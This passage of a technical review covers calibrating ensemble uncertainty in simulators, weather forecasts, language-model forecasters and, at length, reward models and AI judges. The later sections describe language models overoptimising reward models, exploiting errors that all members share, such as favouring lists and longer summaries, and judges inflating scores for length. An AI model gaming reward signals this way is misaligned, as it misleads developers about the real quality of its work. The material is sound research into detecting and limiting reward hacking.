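Each member's own predicted variance could have covered some of the missing uncertainty, but the training program drove it towards zero. For each state, the program draws a random prediction from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then penalises its squared distance from the outcome y. The average penalty is

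(μ − y)² + σ²,

which is always lowest at σ = 0. PETS avoids this by training on the negative log-likelihood. One step ahead, the released network's average σ was 1,827 times smaller than its average error. Li and colleagues had taken the small values as a sign that the robot's environment was nearly free of randomness.

Singh checked this explanation on artificial data with known noise. The squared-distance penalty gave a σ about 22 times too small, while the likelihood gave a typical σ that was nearly right. Neither reproduced how much the noise varied between inputs.

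### One factor per forecast length

A single factor cannot correct a spread that falls further below the error at every step. Singh therefore fitted a separate factor for each forecast length, choosing the value that put 68% of errors within one rescaled standard deviation. Singh fitted each set of factors on nine of the ten recordings and tested it on the tenth. Each row of the table includes all steps up to the stated length, and the single factor is the one that works for one step.

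| Steps | Fitted factor for the standard deviation | Coverage, no correction | Coverage, single factor | Coverage, factor per length | Within two standard deviations, factor per length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3–6.8 | 16.2% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 86.3% |
| 8 | 10.4–12.4 | 10.0% | 50.6% | 68.4% | 85.1% |
| 32 | 16.4–18.8 | 7.0% | 37.1% | 68.3% | 84.5% |
| 100 | 28.9–31.9 | 4.6% | 26.5% | 68.2% | 83.5% |
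| 368 | 40.3–43.0 | 3.6% | 21.2% | 68.2% | 83.6% |

The separate factors corrected coverage within one standard deviation at every length and lowered the CRPS at 100 steps from 0.66 to 0.58. But coverage within two standard deviations stayed near 84% instead of 95%. A Student's t distribution, which allows for uncertainty about the variance, would need about one degree of freedom to match both coverage figures, and its tails would then be too heavy for it to have a finite variance. Pooling steps that need different factors cannot explain the whole shortfall, because the shortfall also appears in one-step forecasts.

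This test may make the method look better than it is, because nobody documented the released network's training data, which may have included all ten recordings. Singh therefore trained new five-member ensembles without two of the recordings, then fitted the factors on one of those two and tested them on the other. Coverage was within ten percentage points of the target in 17 of 36 combinations of ensemble, recording and forecast length. Across five different choices of withheld recordings, it was within that range in 72 of 180 combinations.

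Coverage at 100 steps, pooled over those five choices, was 67%, almost exactly right. The factors were too large for some recordings and too small for others, and these errors cancelled in the average. Each recording contains only two trajectories, so sampling noise probably caused many of the misses. Singh notes that a standard guarantee limits the excess coverage to 1/(n + 1) for n interchangeable calibration recordings, so keeping the excess within ten percentage points takes at least nine recordings.

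Factors from one network also failed on another. Swapping the factors between the released network and Singh's own clearly changed coverage by more than ten points in 52 of 72 comparisons. The practical harm from the wrong spread is still unknown, because Singh did not train any control programs. In one check, rescaling by forecast length did not change the order of the total penalties.

### Scaling a whole covariance matrix

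Forecasts often cover several related quantities. The covariance matrix of their errors has each quantity's error variance on its diagonal, and its other entries show how the errors vary together. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (Yi and Seo, 2026) corrects the whole matrix with one factor for each lead time, which is how far ahead the forecast is made. Their matrix comes from a single network, but the same formula works for a covariance matrix computed across ensemble members if there are enough members for the matrix to have an inverse.

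If e is the list of errors for V quantities and Σ is the predicted covariance matrix, the method computes

d² = eᵀΣ⁻¹e

for each past forecast and multiplies Σ by the average of d²/V. With one quantity, this is the single-factor method that machine-learning researchers use for ensembles. With several, d² also allows for correlation. If two quantities each have a predicted variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, errors of 1 and 1 give d² = 1.1, while errors of 1 and −1 give d² = 10, because the model expects the two to err in the same direction.

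The factor multiplies every variance and covariance by the same amount, so it does not change the correlations. Suppose the model predicts two uncorrelated quantities, each with a variance of 1, but the true variances are 1.5 and 0.5. The average of d² is 2, so the factor is 1 and the predicted variances stay the same. The factor is also 1 if both variances are right but the true correlation is 0.8. The predicted variance of the difference between the quantities is then 2, when it should be 0.4. A bias in the forecast does raise the factor, which widens every interval.

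Yi and Seo tested the method on forecasts of temperature, wind speed, humidity and two measures of pressure at 96 Korean weather stations over six seasons. The factor for the standard deviation rose from 0.92 at a lead time of one hour to 1.17 at 48 hours, so the original covariance was too large at first and too small later. Using one factor for all lead times made the one-hour forecasts worse.

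At 12 hours, the average gap between the mean of d² and its ideal value of 5 fell from 1.32 to 0.61. At 24 hours it stayed at about 1.2 because the correction overshot, lowering the mean of d² from 6.1 to 4.6. The calibration data came from the months just before each test season, so a change of season may explain the overshoot. The energy score, a version of the CRPS for several quantities, worsened slightly at five of the six lead times.

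A common factor cannot correct a wrong correlation between two predicted quantities, as the two pressures show. They are the pressure at the station and the same pressure converted to sea level, so they move almost together. In one version of the network, a lower limit on part of its output prevented it from representing such a strong correlation. Even after rescaling, the predicted variance of their difference at one hour was 10.5 times the mean squared error. Yi and Seo solved the problem by having the network predict the difference directly, which lowered the CRPS of the difference by 40% to 67%. They also describe an extension with a separate factor for each quantity, but it too leaves the correlations unchanged.

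### AI weather ensembles

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI ensemble alongside its physics-based one since July 2025. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, corrected both with EMOS, a regression that weather forecasters introduced in 2005. They tested the corrections on 50-member wind forecasts for 9,246 stations over 79 days in autumn 2025. Their variance map was c² + d²S², with the coefficients squared to keep them from being negative. They fitted the map for each station and lead time by minimizing the CRPS over the latest 60 days.

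Before correction, both ensembles had far too little spread, and the AI ensemble's CRPS was about 4% worse than that of the physics-based one. Both scored worse than using each station's 50 most recent observations as the forecast. After EMOS correction, both were significantly better than this baseline up to 11 days ahead. The physics-based ensemble kept a significant advantage over the AI ensemble only for the first four days and on day 15.

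EMOS also corrects the mean, so the improvement did not come from correcting the variance alone. The corrected spreads were still somewhat too small. Sixty independent errors determine even a constant variance only to within about 18%, and fits based on 30 days of data were unstable for forecasts beyond ten days.

Another approach rescales the members themselves. *Xaurora* (2026), which presents a generative weather model, applies corrections that depend on the variable, the spatial scale and the lead time. The CRPS for temperature two metres above the ground improved by up to 15%, with the largest gains at short lead times, where the original spread was furthest below the error.

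*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) compared EMOS with a method that adjusts its intervals after each new outcome. It tested both on forecasts for 2022 to 2024 from GenCast, NeuralGCM (a hybrid of physics and machine learning) and the European Centre's AI ensemble. Most of the original intervals were too narrow. In the simplest version of the method, a 90% interval widens by 0.9 units after a miss and narrows by 0.1 units after a success. One miss therefore offsets nine successes, so coverage settles at 90% whatever the distribution of the errors.

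EMOS generally improved coverage, while the adaptive method brought it almost exactly to the target. But the guarantee applies only to average coverage over time, not to coverage in particular kinds of weather.

Asch and colleagues also found that the original coverage was worse on days when the outcome was above the 95th percentile for the place and date. This comparison makes any forecast look bad, because it selects days by their outcome. A forecaster who always gave the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of past weather would have a correct 90% interval, but that interval would contain none of these outcomes. It would be fairer to test the forecast on days when it predicted extreme weather.

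### Language-model forecasters

Several language models, or one model with several sets of instructions, can also form an ensemble. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) tested whether disagreement within such an ensemble correlates with its error. The ensemble combined seven investment approaches, all using versions of Google's Gemini, and predicted the returns of 232 assets, mostly shares, over about three months. Ramdowar, who works for the platform that produced the forecasts, compared 928 of them with the actual returns.

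The ensemble's average absolute error rose from 10.3 percentage points in the 25% of forecasts with the least disagreement to 21.1 in the 25% with the most. But the error of a forecast that always predicted no change rose almost identically, from 9.9 to 21.2. The ensemble usually predicted small returns, with a median size of 3.2 percentage points, so its error was mostly the size of the actual return. Disagreement identified assets that were hard to predict, but it didn't show where the ensemble was more accurate than the no-change forecast.

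A recalibration map could still use this information, but past volatility predicted the error better than disagreement did. The quarter of assets with the lowest volatility had an average error of 8.0 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for the quarter with the least disagreement. After Ramdowar controlled for volatility and a few other factors, disagreement had almost no association with the error. The four forecast periods overlapped, and volatility's advantage nearly vanished without the earliest one, so disagreement could be the better predictor in other markets.

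Agreement about direction was no more reliable. When at least six of the seven approaches agreed on whether the price would rise or fall, their average forecast had the correct sign 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. When Ramdowar used the most common direction instead of the average, accuracy in the low-agreement cases rose to 54% and the benefit of agreement disappeared.

When language models share errors, the disagreement between them can understate the error of their average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different models. If three models have equally large, unbiased errors with this correlation, averaging them reduces the error variance by only 15%, about as much as averaging 1.2 independent models would. The paper gives 1.3, which is the upper limit for any number of models. The expected variance between the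 three predictions is 0.23 times one model's error variance, while the error variance of their average is 0.85 times as large as one model's, so the spread is too small by a factor of 3.7. Some of the correlation may come from the events being forecast, because all the models miss in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

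## Reward models and AI judges, 2022 to 2026

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses, usually by predicting which ones people would prefer. Developers train language models to produce high-scoring responses, or generate several responses and keep the one that scores best. Some developers combine several reward models into an ensemble and treat disagreement among the scores as a sign that the average score may be wrong.

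Correcting this spread is harder than correcting the spread of a temperature forecast, because no instrument measures the true reward of a response. People can say which of two responses they prefer, and most comparisons have only one such label.

### Learning scores from comparisons

Most reward models learn from records of a prompt, two responses and the response that a person preferred. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

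P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)), with logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where r is the score. A lead of one point gives a probability of 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training looks for scores that make the recorded preferences as likely as possible.

Only differences between scores affect these probabilities, so each reward model can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this is a problem for ensembles. If one model scores two responses 1 and 2 and another scores them 5 and 6, the models agree completely about the comparison, yet the variance of their scores for each response is 8. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Another solution is to measure the spread of the score differences, which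 is zero in this example.

### Averages and penalties

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores. The first is the average and the second is the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

score = average − λ × variance among the members.

They chose the weight λ based on how well the resulting language model performed, and found that most reasonable values worked. Eisenstein and colleagues tried a similar rule that subtracts the standard deviation.

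As with the penalties used for learned simulators, a developer can absorb the slope of a linear recalibration map into the weight λ. The intercept subtracts the same amount from every score, so it does not change the ranking either. This recalibration therefore matters only for other uses of the spread, such as predicting probabilities.

### What one preference label allows

A label contains some information about the variance because uncertainty about the score difference should pull the predicted probability towards one half. Let m be the ensemble's average score difference, and suppose that the true difference is Gaussian with mean m and variance v. Averaging the logistic curve over this distribution gives approximately

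P = logistic(m/√(1 + πv/8)).

With m = 1, this is 0.73 at v = 0 and 0.65 at v = 4. A developer could therefore fit a recalibration map in three steps:

1. For each comparison in a calibration set, compute the average m and the spread S² of the members' score differences.
2. Set v = a + bS² and calculate P.
3. Choose a and b to minimise the total log loss, which is −ln P if the person preferred the first response and −ln(1 − P) otherwise.

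Log loss is a proper score, so one label per comparison is enough in principle to recalibrate the variance, but each label provides very little information. If the true variance is 4 and m = 1, it takes about 4,600 labels for the log-loss advantage of v = 4 over v = 2 to reach twice its standard error. When each case has a numerical prediction error instead of a label, 85 cases are enough to detect a variance that is half the right size. Comparisons with m = 0 provide no information about the variance, because the probability is 0.5 whatever v is.

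The spread also has to vary between comparisons. If S² is nearly constant, the map divides every m by nearly the same number, and a developer cannot use the labels to tell this from a change in the units of the score. Even when S² varies, a developer who also fits the scale of the scores cannot determine the intercept, because multiplying every m by √2 and replacing v = S² with v = 2.55 + 2S² leaves every probability unchanged. The developer can then learn from the labels only how quickly P should move towards one half as the spread grows.

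Labelling errors can also be mistaken for variance. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60% to 75%, and deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons in some of their experiments. Flipping a quarter of labels at random turns a probability of 0.73 into 0.62, as would a variance of about 9. The two explanations can be told apart on comparisons with a large score difference, m. At m = 4, flipping the labels gives a probability of 0.74, while the variance gives 0.87.

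Labels that record the strength of a preference would help calibration. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) notes that the usual training harms it by turning preferences of 51% and 99% into the same label. The paper suggests asking an AI annotator for its confidence and training on that number with the Brier score.

No published study appears to have fitted a map from the spread of a reward-model ensemble to its error variance. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the main way to estimate uncertainty in reward models, usually with the variance among members as the estimate. The nearest published correction is for process reward models, which score partial solutions to a problem. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) retrains such a model to predict percentiles of the probability that a partial solution will succeed. Calibration is easier here because a developer can have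 a language model finish the same partial solution many times and count the correct answers. The method uses a single model rather than an ensemble.

### How well the spread follows the error

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used an artificial reward because the true one was unavailable. They trained a reward model on a full set of human comparisons between summaries and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then drew labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on part of the data, and measured how far each ensemble's predictions were from the first model's probabilities.

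The variance among ensemble members was only weakly related to this error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the highest value reported. Some increase is expected, since a variance estimated from more members is less noisy.

The correlation has a ceiling here, as it does for weather forecasts, so a value of 0.36 does not by itself show that the spread was poor. *POETS* (2026) also derives such a ceiling. It trains an ensemble of language models with implied rewards and correlates the variance of those rewards with their squared errors on molecular design tasks, where the true score is known.

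Gleave and Irving's other experiment is stronger evidence that the ensemble's spread was uninformative. They used the ensemble to select comparisons for people to label, each time taking the one out of 16 on which its members disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated even without an informative spread.

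Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar. All of them started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the final layer's starting weights and in the comparisons they trained on.

### Ensembles under training pressure

When a language model trains against a fixed reward model, its score usually keeps rising after the real quality of its responses has begun to fall. Coste and colleagues studied this overoptimisation by using a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the ground truth and training much smaller reward models on its preferences. Their standard ensemble had five members with different random seeds.

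When used to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles improved true performance over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Taking the lowest score or penalising the variance prevented overoptimisation in this test, but taking the plain average did not when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model.

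When the language model trained on the average score, the variance among the reward models grew almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. With noisy labels and a variance penalty, it grew by about 20%. The language model trained on the average had therefore been moving towards responses that some reward models overrated and others did not.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

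Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model rated the response chosen by the ensemble with different pretraining above an ordinary response 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model. These ensembles used the plain average of their members' scores, and subtracting the standard deviation usually made little difference.

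Some errors affected every member of the ensemble. After training for helpfulness, about half of the responses contained lists, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. All the reward models favoured these changes, so a penalty for disagreement could not prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can move responses so far from the preference data that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

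### A ten-member ensemble from 2025

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, used the spread directly in training. They trained one complete reward model, froze its main body and then trained ten output layers, each with 2,048 weights. Although the ten resulting models shared everything else, the variance among their scores averaged more than 4 on each of four sets of test prompts. The score differences also varied substantially, so constant offsets did not explain the disagreement.

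Ordinary training subtracts a penalty when the language model makes a response more likely than the original model did. Banerjee and colleagues multiplied this penalty by the variance S², so the model could change less where the reward models gave differing scores. They trained the small language model GPT-2 80 times with the variance and 80 times without it, then scored the results with a larger reward model, which they treated as the truth. Of the models trained with the variance, 5% scored below the original, compared with 29% of those trained without it. The average scores were similar.

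It is unclear how much of this benefit came from identifying where the scores were unreliable. The ordinary method weighted the penalty by 1 everywhere, while a typical S² was above 3, so the new method probably also penalized more strongly overall. Comparing the new method with a constant penalty of the same average strength would separate the two effects.

Adding an intercept to the variance would change the relative penalties on different responses, so the size of the variance matters here. Banerjee and colleagues used the raw sample variance of the ten scores, S², without fitting it to observed errors. Their theory assumes that S² is the error variance of the score used in training, which was the average of the ten. If the ten output layers made independent errors, the error variance of that average would be only S²/10. If the frozen body caused a large error in all ten, the error variance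 could be much greater than S².

### When disagreement represents people

Disagreement among reward models can also represent disagreement among people. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) trained ensembles whose members split between responses in the same proportions as people. If 70% of annotators prefer response A, members with 70% of the total weight should also rank A higher. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the two shares.

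The method trains the ensemble members one at a time. Each new member learns the gap between the annotators' vote share and the current ensemble's, and the method then adjusts all the weights. A small ensemble can be enough. If each of M members copied a randomly chosen annotator, the expected squared error of the vote share would be at most 1/(4M), or 0.01 with 25 members.

Halpern and colleagues prove that using n annotators instead of the whole population adds the same amount to every ensemble's expected loss. For a true share p, that amount is p(1 − p)/n, so at p = 0.7 it is 0.21 with one annotator and 0.05 with four. The best ensemble therefore stays the best on average, even with one label per comparison, although the loss is noisier. Their four datasets averaged 3.5 to 10 annotators per comparison, though in one of them the annotators were models.

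In all four datasets, two to four ensemble members were enough to beat the best possible single reward model that always votes for the majority's choice. This baseline is easy to beat because it predicts a share of either 0% or 100% for every comparison. A single Bradley–Terry model can also predict shares in between, such as 70%.

The spread of this ensemble's votes describes how much people disagree, which is outcome noise rather than model error. Penalising this spread would push the language model away from responses that divide people, even where the ensemble predicted the disagreement exactly. Even when the vote is unanimous, all the members may be wrong about what people want.

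### Errors that judges share

An AI judge is a language model that developers ask to grade responses. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse panels of judges and reward models together. In the simplest version of their analysis, each score is the true quality of the response, plus an error common to the whole panel, plus an error specific to that judge. All the errors are independent and average to zero. For M judges, the error variance of the average score is

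shared variance + individual variance/M,

and the expected disagreement is

(M − 1)/M × individual variance.

Afrin and Shihab divide by M when they calculate disagreement, so their figure is slightly smaller than the sample variance S². Here are two invented panels of five judges.

| Panel | Shared variance | Individual variance | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
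| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Panel B's members disagree four times as much as panel A's, but panel B has less than half the error variance. A developer who measured panel A's errors would multiply that panel's disagreement by 2.75, but the correct factor for panel B is 0.31.

A developer cannot determine the part of the error that all the judges share from the scores alone. Suppose all five judges give a long response 7 points. It may deserve 7, or it may deserve 5 and every judge may have added 2 points for length. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two. Afrin and Shihab prove this for any error that all the judges share, unless the developer has an outside measure of quality or makes further assumptions about the errors.

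### Noisy references

Developers often use a stronger judge as the outside measure, but that judge also makes errors. When they subtract its score from each panel member's score, its error affects every difference equally and looks like an error the panel shares. If the stronger judge has an independent error with variance 0.6, panel B's disagreement stays at 1.6, but its measured error variance rises from 0.5 to 1.1, the true value for panel A.

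Two references can remove this inflation, just as two outcomes for one input separate noise from model error. The developer measures the panel's error against each reference and calculates the covariance between the two sets of errors. If the references' own errors are independent of each other and of the panel's, they cancel on average.

Afrin and Shihab tested this on 200,000 simulated errors with a true variance of 0.625. With one reference, the estimated variance rose from 0.62 to 1.63 as the variance of the reference's error increased from 0 to 1. With two references, it stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

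The remedy fails if the references make the same mistakes as the judges. If both references share panel A's entire common error, such as a preference for long responses, that error cancels out of the differences, and the measured error variance is 0.1 instead of 1.1. A second language model is therefore a weaker safeguard than a different kind of check, such as running a program or comparing an answer with the known solution.

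### Audits of real judges

Afrin and Shihab audited panels of up to four reward models from three model families. Averaging four models removed about a third of the error variance, as much as averaging about 1.5 independent judges would. Four independent judges would have removed three quarters. The audit used another reward model as its only reference, so noise in that reference may have made the models' shared error look larger than it was.

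They also compared two possible references from different families. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two measures of the same quality with independent errors should not be negatively correlated, so these references did not meet the remedy's conditions. The remedy has worked only in the simulations.

Mathematics problems have known answers, so they allow a better reference. In another audit, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and 44 problems had at least one correct answer. Selecting answers by the average score of five reward models gave a correct answer for 12 problems. The number was 13 with a rule that penalised disagreement and 9 with the single reward model that had done best on earlier problems. Across all possible panels, increasing the size from one reward model to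 five raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the other rules was clearly better than the plain average.

Afrin and Shihab tried to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the error variance from 80 pairs of answers, without assuming a particular error distribution. The allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical variance estimate was 0.017. They calculated that a useful limit would take around 100,000 pairs.

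### Choosing the highest score

A recalibration map that is accurate for ordinary responses can be inaccurate for responses selected for their high scores. The highest-scoring of many responses is likely to be good, but the ensemble's score for it is also likely to be too high.

Suppose the true quality of responses to a prompt has a variance of 1, and the ensemble's average score has an independent Gaussian error, also with a variance of 1. The error is now the score minus the true quality. A correct map predicts an error variance of 1. The table shows how the error changes when a developer keeps the highest-scoring response.

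| Number of responses | Average error | Mean squared error | Errors within one predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 68% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.3 | 60% |
| 32 | 1.46 | 2.8 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 5.8 | 4% |

The spread may not reveal this. If the members' individual errors are independent and Gaussian with equal variances, the spread does not depend on the average score, so selecting a high average leaves the typical spread unchanged. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the spread grew during training, but it cannot reflect the part of the growing error that all the members share. Penalising disagreement favours responses on which the members agree, including those they all overrate.

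Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on this effect. If the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian with variance v, the average error of the response selected from K candidates is at most √(2v ln K), apart from any constant offset for the prompt. With 32 responses, the limit is 2.8 for panel A and 1.9 for panel B. Going from 32 responses to 1,024 raises the limit by only 41%. In the audit with three model families, using four reward models instead of one reduced the average error of the selected response from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. These figures come from single panels measured against a learned reference.

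A developer with a trustworthy reference can correct the score as well as the variance. In the example, half of any difference in score is error, so the best estimate of a response's quality is halfway between its score and the average score. The remaining error variance is 0.5, and selection doesn't change it because the correction already uses the score that determined the choice. EMOS corrects weather forecasts in the same way. The correction depends on the relation between score and quality still holding at the highest scores, and the best of 1,000 responses typically outscores more than 99.9% of ordinary ones. The calibration set therefore needs to include many responses selected in the same way.

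Reinforcement learning is harder to correct because each update changes the language model's responses. Afrin and Shihab's limit holds for a search that reacts to earlier scores only if the errors keep the assumed distribution at every step, whatever the search has already found. Otherwise the developer needs to recalibrate with new labels for the updated model's responses, and the next round of training can make that calibration out of date too.
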